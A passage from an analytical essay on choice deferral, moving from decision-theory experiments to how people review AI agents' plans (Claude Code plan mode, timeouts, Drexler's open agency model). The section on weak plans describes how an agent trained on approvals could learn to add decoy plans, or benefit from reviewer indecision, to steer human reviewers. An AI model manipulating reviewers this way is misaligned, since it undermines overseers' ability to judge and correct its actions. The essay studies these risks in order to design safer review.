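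The main argument that this is possible is the small-improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces it to the remark by Savage behind the Paris and Rome example. If the traveller were indifferent between the cities, a free drink with the Rome trip would settle her choice, but it does not. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied the same reasoning to a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and concluded that the two are incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang concluded that they are comparable and "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

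The argument assumes that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Van Hees and colleagues prove that the argument is valid exactly when this holds for the three options. Someone who rejects this assumption can say that the traveller is indifferent between Paris and each version of Rome, even though one Rome trip is better than the other. That ranking is complete, and she still has a trip at least as good as the other two.

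Her indifference may leave her open to exploitation, though. Suppose she holds the Rome trip with the drink. Because she is indifferent, she is willing to swap it for Paris, and then Paris for Rome without the drink. She then pays a little to get the drink back, and ends up with the trip she started with and less money. If she instead ranks neither city above the other, nor the two as equal, and so refuses one-for-one swaps between them, nobody can lead her around this loop. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that, if avoiding such loops is enough for rational choice, the small-improvement argument may reveal a problem only for people whose rankings are complete.

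The traveller may instead have a definite preference that she hasn't worked out yet, and the drink's value may be too small to matter compared with her uncertainty. In that case, like the homeowner with two plans, she might benefit from thinking longer.

Even if her preferences really are incomplete, they do not justify staying at home. Van Hees and colleagues distinguish an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. If she can't rank Paris and Rome, neither is optimal but both are maximal. Staying at home is not maximal if she prefers either city to it. By the weaker standard of maximality, she may therefore choose either trip, but staying at home is a mistake.

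Gerasimou uses the stricter standard. In his model of indecisive people, a person chooses only when one option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defers. He calls such deferral rational because whenever the person does choose, she gets a most preferred option. This leaves open what she loses when she defers.

A person who defers loses little if she can come back. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies people who leave their options open when in doubt. Under the theory's usual assumptions, anyone who follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive prefers flexibility in general. Such a person would reserve both encyclopedias and return next week, whereas Schelling kept neither available unless he meant to come back.

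### Are forced choices less consistent?

If people sometimes can't rank the options, making them choose anyway may produce arbitrary answers, which may contradict one another. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested this by letting some people defer and making others choose.

Researchers showed students menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each student, who made a final choice from it, and one student in four received the headset. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second, while those who switched from an earlier choice paid £4 and £6. Students could try the headsets before the final choice in the first experiment, but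 got no new information in the second.

About a third of the students who could defer did so at least once, and on average students deferred on about one menu in six. They deferred about as often when waiting brought no information. Even then, deferring could make sense, because a student who thought there was more than a 1 in 12 chance that she would later pay £6 to switch was better off deferring for £0.50. In the second experiment, a deferral also cost only half a penny on average, since the researchers drew one menu in 26 and rewarded one student in four.

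The researchers then checked whether each student had made contradictory choices, such as picking headset A over B from one menu and B over A from another.

| Students whose choices were fully consistent | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 57% | 71% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

When the two experiments are combined, the difference among all students is unlikely to be chance, though neither experiment is convincing alone. The bottom rows, which come from a personality questionnaire, suggest that forcing a choice mainly affects indecisive people.

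The gap is partly an artifact, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves, and someone who always defers is perfectly consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting how often random choices from the same menus would have passed the test. The figures became 57% and 61%, which reduced the gap from 14 points to 4. The same correction would presumably narrow the gap for indecisive students, who deferred more. Students who had to choose also became more consistent with practice, and ignoring everyone's first five choices reduced the uncorrected gap from 14 points to 8.

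Some students also deferred for reasons unrelated to comparing options. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 58 people who deferred when the menu had only one headset and kept 86 others in that group. They report that their main results hold, and are statistically stronger, when the 58 are included.

Among students who deferred, 81% gave answers that fitted Gerasimou's model of incomplete preferences better than a model in which people always choose their favorite. But the second model treats every deferral as an error, so it was very unlikely to fit these students better. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not prove that the students' preferences were incomplete.

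Dohmen and Gerasimou count three studies in which optional choices were more consistent than forced ones, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no overall difference in a similar experiment with pairs of gambles. Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment had no forced group, but it shows when people defer. They gave 308 people the same 15 menus of gambles five times each, and charged £0.50 or €0.50 if a deferred menu came up for payment. People rarely deferred, and mostly when no gamble was clearly best or the gambles were complicated. The number of people whose choices fitted value maximization nearly doubled between the first and last rounds, although nobody received any feedback. Thinking about a choice again can therefore help even without new facts.

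People sometimes hesitate because they are indifferent between the options, in which case they have no reason to defer. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select as many items as they liked from menus of gift cards. Anyone who selected everything received one item at random, so selecting everything made sense only for someone who liked all the items equally. With two items on the menu, people selected both 16% of the time.

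People who can't decide may also be content to let chance decide. In an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, people could choose a gamble with known odds, choose one with unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. Half of them used the device more than once. Schelling could likewise have tossed a coin to choose an encyclopedia instead of buying none.

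Evidence that forced choices are less consistent would mean that a forced answer is a poor record of what someone wants, but not that she would have been better off choosing nothing. It would therefore matter more to researchers than to the person choosing. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also argues that forced answers are poor records, because a choice that a person makes while torn or indifferent looks the same in the data as one she firmly endorses.

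### Putting off important decisions

The homeowner's inquiry was more useful when the plans might differ more, so people should take longer over important decisions. Krijnen and colleagues tested whether people also do this when waiting has no benefit. In each of their seven experiments, online participants imagined a decision that was either more or less important.

| Decision | Deferred when less important | Deferred when more important |
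|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan affecting 3% or 80% of retirement income | 69% | 87% |
| The same, with freedom to switch or quit at any time | 65% | 79% |
| Laptop that the buyer can or cannot return | 21% | 33% |
| Career course with little or great impact, waiting is free | 15% | 28% |
| Career course with little or great impact, waiting costs $20 | 11% | 22% |
| Apartment for two months or two years, one on offer | 58% | 78% |
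| Apartment for two months or two years, two on offer | 40% | 53% |
| The same, one on offer (repeat) | 57% | 78% |
| The same, two on offer with a bigger price gap (repeat) | 51% | 60% |
| The same, one of two clearly better | 40% | 46% |

Waiting was sensible in the first row, because participants could read about other plans on a website. The laptop result is also easy to defend, because a buyer with six months to return a laptop can use it to find out whether she likes it, while a buyer who can't return it has to think it through before buying.

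The career course study comes closest to testing pure delay. All three courses began in twelve months, no further information was available, and participants could enroll now or a month later. Of the 81 people who read that the choice had a huge effect on their future, 18 gave up a $20 discount to wait. This may not have been a mistake. If one course is better than the other two and a month's reflection would show which, reflection gains two thirds of the difference on average over choosing at random. Waiting is then worth $20 if the best course is better by at least $30, which is a small sum in a career. This argument does not apply to the 9 of 81 people who gave up the discount after reading that the choice had almost no impact. The discount was hypothetical for both groups.

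Deferring is harder to excuse when people are free to switch retirement plans later. Participants who enrolled could save while looking for a better plan, so enrolling was at least as good as waiting, except for the effort of switching. Most people deferred anyway, including 65% of those for whom the plan mattered little. Deferring at all was a mistake here, and it was more common when the decision was more important.

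In the apartment experiments, participants deferred less when they saw two conflicting apartments than when they saw one (47% versus 68% in the first version, 55% versus 67% in the second). This is the opposite of the pattern that makes Schelling look irrational, and it agrees with Mochon's finding that people dislike having a single option.

Krijnen and colleagues don't consider it irrational in general to put off important decisions, because importance is a quick and usually sound guide to how much time a decision deserves. It misleads people when taking more time wouldn't improve the decision. The researchers worry about pension campaigns in particular. They asked 100 people what would happen if an expert explained to employees why saving for retirement matters. Three quarters expected more employees to join the plan, and nobody expected fewer. But the experiments suggest that such a talk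 could make some employees put the decision off.

Krijnen and colleagues expect it would work better to stress that people can change their minds. Their laptop buyers deferred less when they could return the machine. But when the researchers told participants in the retirement scenario that they could switch or quit at any time, deferral was only about 6 points lower than in the first experiment, which could be due to chance.

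## What happens when reviewers of AI plans defer?

In most of the experiments so far, the options stayed the same while people hesitated. But a plan reviewer, who approves, rejects or sends back an AI system's plans before the system carries them out, can ask for another plan and often have it within minutes. Some systems go ahead without her if she takes too long.

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues that people should divide an important task among several AI systems instead of giving it to one that both plans and acts. Several models would propose different plans, other systems would criticise them, and separate systems would carry out the selected plan in small steps, with fixed schedules and budgets. Because one system carries out another's plan, the plan must be readable by others, and Drexler thinks a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He expects most plans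 to go unused, so refusing plans is a normal part of his design.

Current agent tools are simpler and usually show one plan at a time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which it reads files and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the user's code until the user approves. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar feature and recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, but not for simple changes. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The prototype writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit, and starts only after the user accepts.

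Mozannar and colleagues expect this to save effort, because correcting a misunderstanding before a task starts takes much less work than correcting it hours later. In one example, a user asks the agent to buy a laptop charger, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's site sells it, so she can fix the plan even though her request was clear.

Users already see lists of options for smaller decisions. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company examined 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code. When the software stopped of its own accord, its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to let the user choose between proposed approaches. (Anthropic used Claude itself to sort the reasons.)

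### What each answer leads to

A reviewer with several plans in front of her can answer in six ways.

| Answer | What the system does next |
|---|---|
| Approve one plan | Carries it out |
| Approve several | Runs them separately, if the tool allows it and the plans do not interfere with each other |
| Send a plan back for changes | Revises it and shows it again |
| Ask for more plans | Writes another plan and adds it to the menu |
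| Refuse all | Stops, or continues with whatever it was doing before |
| Not reply | Waits, skips the question, refuses on her behalf or picks an option, depending on the tool and its settings |

In Claude Code, a reviewer who approves a plan can still check each edit herself or leave the checking to an automated classifier. Approving several plans makes sense only if they can coexist. For example, an agent can build two drafts of a web page for comparison, but it should not pay the same bill in two ways.

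Refusing can be harder than approving. Claude Code's plan prompt normally offers two ways to say yes and one way to keep planning. A reviewer who wants neither to approve the plan nor to keep planning has to press Escape. Pressing Shift+Tab, which leaves plan mode at other times, approves the plan. In xAI's tool, she can leave the approval screen by pressing q.

If the reviewer does not reply, a request can stay open indefinitely while the agent waits, or the program can shut down and resume later, according to Anthropic's *處理批准和使用者輸入*, a guide for developers who build on the company's agent software. When Claude Code runs with nobody at the keyboard, it starts by default in a mode that denies any action needing approval, unless the user has set a rule that allows it.

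However, when coding tools ask users which approach to take, they sometimes continue without an answer. In July 2026, the blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* reported that Claude Code had begun to choose for the user after 60 seconds without an answer. According to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting*, users can lengthen the limit or turn it off, and when time runs out, the software takes whichever option is selected in the dialog. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, complains that the agent asked up to ten questions at once, some of which needed investigation, and continued before the user had finished answering.

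"Leaving things as they are" can therefore mean three things. Suppose an agent proposes two plans for replacing a company's nightly backup, and the reviewer can't decide between them. If the old backup has already stopped, nothing gets copied until she answers. If it is still running, the company keeps a backup that somebody thought needed replacing, which would not count as deferral by Gerasimou's standard. If the request has a time limit, the agent may switch to the highlighted plan without her answer.

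A time limit mostly affects the decisions that people find hard, since those take longest, as in Bhatia and Mullett's film experiment. If a reviewer hesitates because two plans are about equally good, she loses little when the software picks one. But she may be checking something odd she noticed in the highlighted plan, and the software will then approve that plan when time runs out.

### Asking for one more plan

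A reviewer who cannot choose between two plans may ask for a third, hoping it will be clearly better. Suppose every plan is worth between 90 and 100 to her, with all values in that range equally likely, and each request reduces her net value by 1 because of the time spent waiting and reading. The table assumes she can judge each plan's value exactly.

| Plans on the menu | Average value of the best plan | Its average lead over the second best | Pairs of plans to compare | Cost of requests | Value left after the cost |
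|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 1 | 0 | 96.7 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 96.5 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 6 | 2 | 96.0 |
| 6 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 15 | 4 | 94.6 |

The third plan raises the value of the best one by 0.8 on average but costs 1. By the sixth plan, she has spent so much that she would have done better tossing a coin between the first two, which would have given her 95 on average.

Seeing more plans does not make the decision easier either, because the best plans move closer together. Suppose she will approve a plan only if it leads the next best by at least 4 points. She approves one of the first two 36% of the time. In another 13% of cases, she approves one after asking for more. In the remaining 51% she never approves anything, however many plans she sees, because once one plan is worth more than 96, no later plan can beat it by 4.

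She would do better to look at how good her best plan is and ignore how far ahead of the others it is. Getting another plan is worthwhile only if her best one is worth less than about 95.5, because above that a new plan has too little room to improve on it. The same reasoning applies to the homeowner choosing between two kitchens.

Asking for another plan is much more useful if the new plan can be very different. If plans were worth anything between 0 and 100, a third plan would raise the value of the best by 8.3 on average, and asking for it would still subtract 1. This is a good reason for Drexler's proposal to rely on diverse plans from diverse models. A reviewer who asks the same agent for "another option" is more likely to get a slight variation on what she already has.

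Plans that arrive one after another may also encourage her to keep asking for more. Basu and Savani (2017), in *Choosing One at a Time?*, describe research by Mogilner and colleagues in which people chose among five chocolates. People who read the descriptions one at a time were less happy with their choice, and more likely to change it, than people who saw all five together. Mogilner and colleagues think this is because people seeing one option at a time hope the next will be better. A reviewer can keep hoping indefinitely when an agent can always write another plan.

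### How people review plans now

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 online participants work with an AI agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and wrote a plan for each task. Three plans were perfect and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half of each group could correct the agent's actions as it worked. Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The table combines the groups that could and could not correct the agent's actions.

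| Task | Plan quality without editing (1 to 5) | Plan quality with editing | Correct result without editing | Correct result with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 11% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 75% | 70% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.8 | 43% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.5 | 92% | 78% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.7 | 94% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 15% | 12% |

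Editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange. That plan put two transactions in one step, and the agent always missed one of them unless someone split the step. Editing made the alarm plan worse, and the agent then set the alarms correctly less often. Some decline was likely, because the alarm plan was already perfect and 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans did so at least once. The card and repair plans were flawed, but editing did not improve them.

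Participants were also poor at telling good plans from bad ones. He and colleagues asked them whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed ones, and about the same share distrusted the perfect ones. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the card payment worked three times in four anyway. But more than 80% of these participants trusted the currency plan, which never worked without editing.

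Users of Claude Code seem more willing to object. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of the plans the software presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The 39% is not a deferral rate, because users have to choose "keep planning" whether they want a small correction or think the whole idea is wrong, and Anthropic does not say how many fall into each group.

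The company also tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

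That decline looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, because it used the results to justify making the classifier the default in place of human approval. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming everything, but he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

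Users supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier analysis, newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many people apparently prefer to let the agent start and stop it if something goes wrong. That avoids a hard decision in advance, but it works only if they are watching and can undo what the agent has done.

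None of these studies tests whether a second good plan makes reviewers hold back. He and colleagues showed one plan for each task and gave participants no way to refuse it, and Anthropic's 39% figure is for plans that users see one at a time. An experiment could show reviewers either one plan or two equally good ones, tell both groups what will happen if they approve nothing, and count how many in each group approve nothing. If 39% turned down a single plan, the experiment would need about 270 reviewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point rise, and about 1,060 per group for a 6-point rise. For now, the closest evidence comes from consumers and doctors, and the 2025 trial with doctors suggests that reviewers who see several similar plans might approve one more readily.

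### Weak plans that help other plans win

Suppose an agent has one mediocre plan. It can show the reviewer that plan alone or beside a version that costs more and takes longer. The worse version gives her no reason to think better of the first, but it may make her more likely to approve it, as students in Dhar's study bought more often when the second product was clearly inferior. Simonson's findings suggest that reviewers who must justify their decisions to others would be especially susceptible.

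If developers train a system on which menus lead to approval, and menus with a weak plan lead to approval more often, the system will learn to include weak plans, even if nobody designed it to trick reviewers. The developers might take the rising approval rate as a sign that the plans are getting better.

A weak plan can make a reviewer more likely to approve the plan beside it only if the reviewer notices the first plan's weakness. Participants in He and colleagues' study often did not notice, so a reviewer might approve the weak plan instead. That may be a more serious risk than approving the better of two mediocre plans.

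In Drexler's arrangement, a separate critic could remove dominated plans before the reviewer sees them. She loses no plan she would want to choose, but if only one plan is left, she can't tell whether the agent considered any others. Alternatively, she could first see each plan alone and say whether she would accept it if it were the only one, then compare them. This is close to what Redelmeier suggested to doctors, and it would reveal when she accepts a plan only because the one beside it is worse.

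A proposer might also gain from adding a good plan. If silence counts as approval of the highlighted option, anything that makes the choice harder makes that option more likely to be adopted. If silence leaves an earlier plan running, whoever benefits from that plan gains when the reviewer cannot choose between its replacements. Both strategies depend on good options making people hesitate, which the large replications have put in doubt. Even so, designers can easily guard against them by ensuring that the system proposing the plans never benefits when a reviewer fails to choose.

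### When refusing is safer than approving

Time limits would probably reduce deferral when the plans are closely matched, as they did in Dhar and Nowlis's experiments. But a reviewer in a hurry may approve a plan because it is cheaper and miss the step that deletes the customer records. Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands that even a small drop in refusals would be a concern.

The argument for treating no answer as a refusal is that a reviewer can usually approve an action later, but cannot always undo one the agent has taken. Anthropic called asking for approval of every file change and command "a safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its March 2026 announcement of the classifier. Claude Code still follows this principle by denying an action when the classifier returns no verdict on it.

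Not approving a plan can also do harm. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee asks an AI agent to book a seat on a shuttle to work the next day. If she waits until morning to approve the booking, she may not get a seat. A commenter on Drexler's post raises the same problem on a larger scale, doubting that a group of people and AI systems deliberating over plans could act fast enough to stop a dangerous AI, or cheaply enough to compete with simpler systems. Another replies that AI systems can do most of the evaluation, since people could not check plans of that size anyway. That would be faster, but it would also remove most of the human review.

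People also switch off a safe default when it is too much trouble. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks or told the software to stop prompting them about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

Whether refusing is better depends on how bad a failure would be and what the reviewer would lose by waiting. Suppose a plan gains 10 if it works, and there is a 5% chance that it fails. If a failure loses 100, approving gains 4.5 on average (9.5 minus 5). If a failure loses 1,000, approving loses 40.5 on average (9.5 minus 50), so the reviewer should refuse unless she would lose more than 40.5 by leaving things as they are.

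This suggests that when a reviewer doesn't respond, the software can reasonably pick an option and continue if the possible loss is small and she could easily reverse the result, but should treat her silence as refusal if she could not reverse it. Irreversible actions seem rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate came from Claude, which saw each action in isolation, so it may have missed losses that build up over several steps.

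### Better ways to ask for a decision

The easiest improvement is to state what will happen if the reviewer does not answer. A request could read: "The old backup is still running and has about nine days of space left. If you do not answer, it will continue, and neither new plan will start." The reviewer can then compare the old backup with the new plans and see that not answering is also a choice. The time limits in Claude Code and Cursor annoyed users partly because users did not know that the agent would continue if they did not answer.

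Designers could also show the consequences of delay. A reviewer who sees that nine days of space remain knows that she can think until tomorrow but not until next month, which she needs to know to judge whether more information is worth waiting for. There is little evidence that putting a price on delay changes behavior much. In the experiments by Krijnen and colleagues, charging people $20 to wait coincided with a drop in deferral of only 4 to 6 points. A request that shows the consequences of delay but not those of a mistake would also push people towards approval, so it should show both. The agent should count each further plan against a budget that the reviewer can see.

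Showing a reviewer the plans side by side may help her find the best one. In seven experiments, Basu and Savani asked people to choose among options such as consumer products and gambles. People chose the objectively best option more often when they saw all the options together than when they saw them one at a time. This held both when one option obviously dominated the others, as with a product that was better on all five features, and when the dominance was hard to see. Basu and Savani attribute the improvement to deeper thinking, because the differences are easier to compare when people see everything at once.

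Basu and Savani's results support comparison tables for plans, with some limits. Every experiment had a correct answer, and they measured whether people found it, not whether people chose at all. When each plan is better in some respect, a table may only make the trade-off more obvious. A table may also increase how much a weak plan makes the one beside it look better, because the reviewer can easily see which is worse. The benefit disappeared when Basu and Savani gave people more to process. Mozannar and colleagues let users run many tasks at once and expect human attention to be the main limit, so busy reviewers may gain the least from a table.

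Basu and Savani also cite a study of 83 decisions by the board of a German company. Eight years later, its executives rated 43% of the decisions between two options as very good, but only 6% of the decisions about whether to accept a single option. The number of options wasn't randomized, and boards may consider a second option only when they have time to decide properly. Still, the result is a reason not to solve deferral by always showing reviewers one plan.

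The most useful change may be to ask why the reviewer did not approve any of the plans, because different reasons call for different next steps. McElfresh and colleagues found no single explanation that fitted everyone who declined to choose between two patients.

| Why the reviewer approved nothing | What the system should do next |
|---|---|
| No plan is good enough | Ask what is wrong, then write a different kind of plan or stop |
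| The plans seem equally good | Offer to pick one at random |
| Each plan is better in some respect | Ask how much one advantage is worth in terms of the other |
| She needs a particular fact | Find it, and say how long that will take |
| The plans are too long to check | Shorten them, or ask for approval of the first step only |
| Somebody else should decide | Send the plans to that person |
| She was away | Keep the request open |

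An agent that responds to every hesitation with another plan is right only in the first of these cases. If the reviewer is torn between two good plans, a question about the trade-off is more likely to help, since Dhar's students deferred less after they had practiced putting a price on features. Claude Code's "keep planning" option lets the reviewer say what she wants changed, but it is less useful when she wants nothing changed and cannot choose.

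People do not always know why they hesitate, as Shafir and colleagues warned, and a long form would make refusing more trouble than approving. Letting reviewers click a reason on a short list, or skip the question, would avoid most of that. The answers would also matter to developers who train AI systems on reviewers' decisions. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of 16 people voting between two options. When everyone has to choose, the first option wins 10 to 6. When people may decline, the first gets 4 votes, the second gets 5, and 7 people decline. If the researcher assumes those 7 were indifferent and splits each of their votes equally, the second option wins 8.5 to 7.5. A developer who counts every deferral as a tie could therefore train a system to propose the plan that most reviewers would have turned down if they had to choose.
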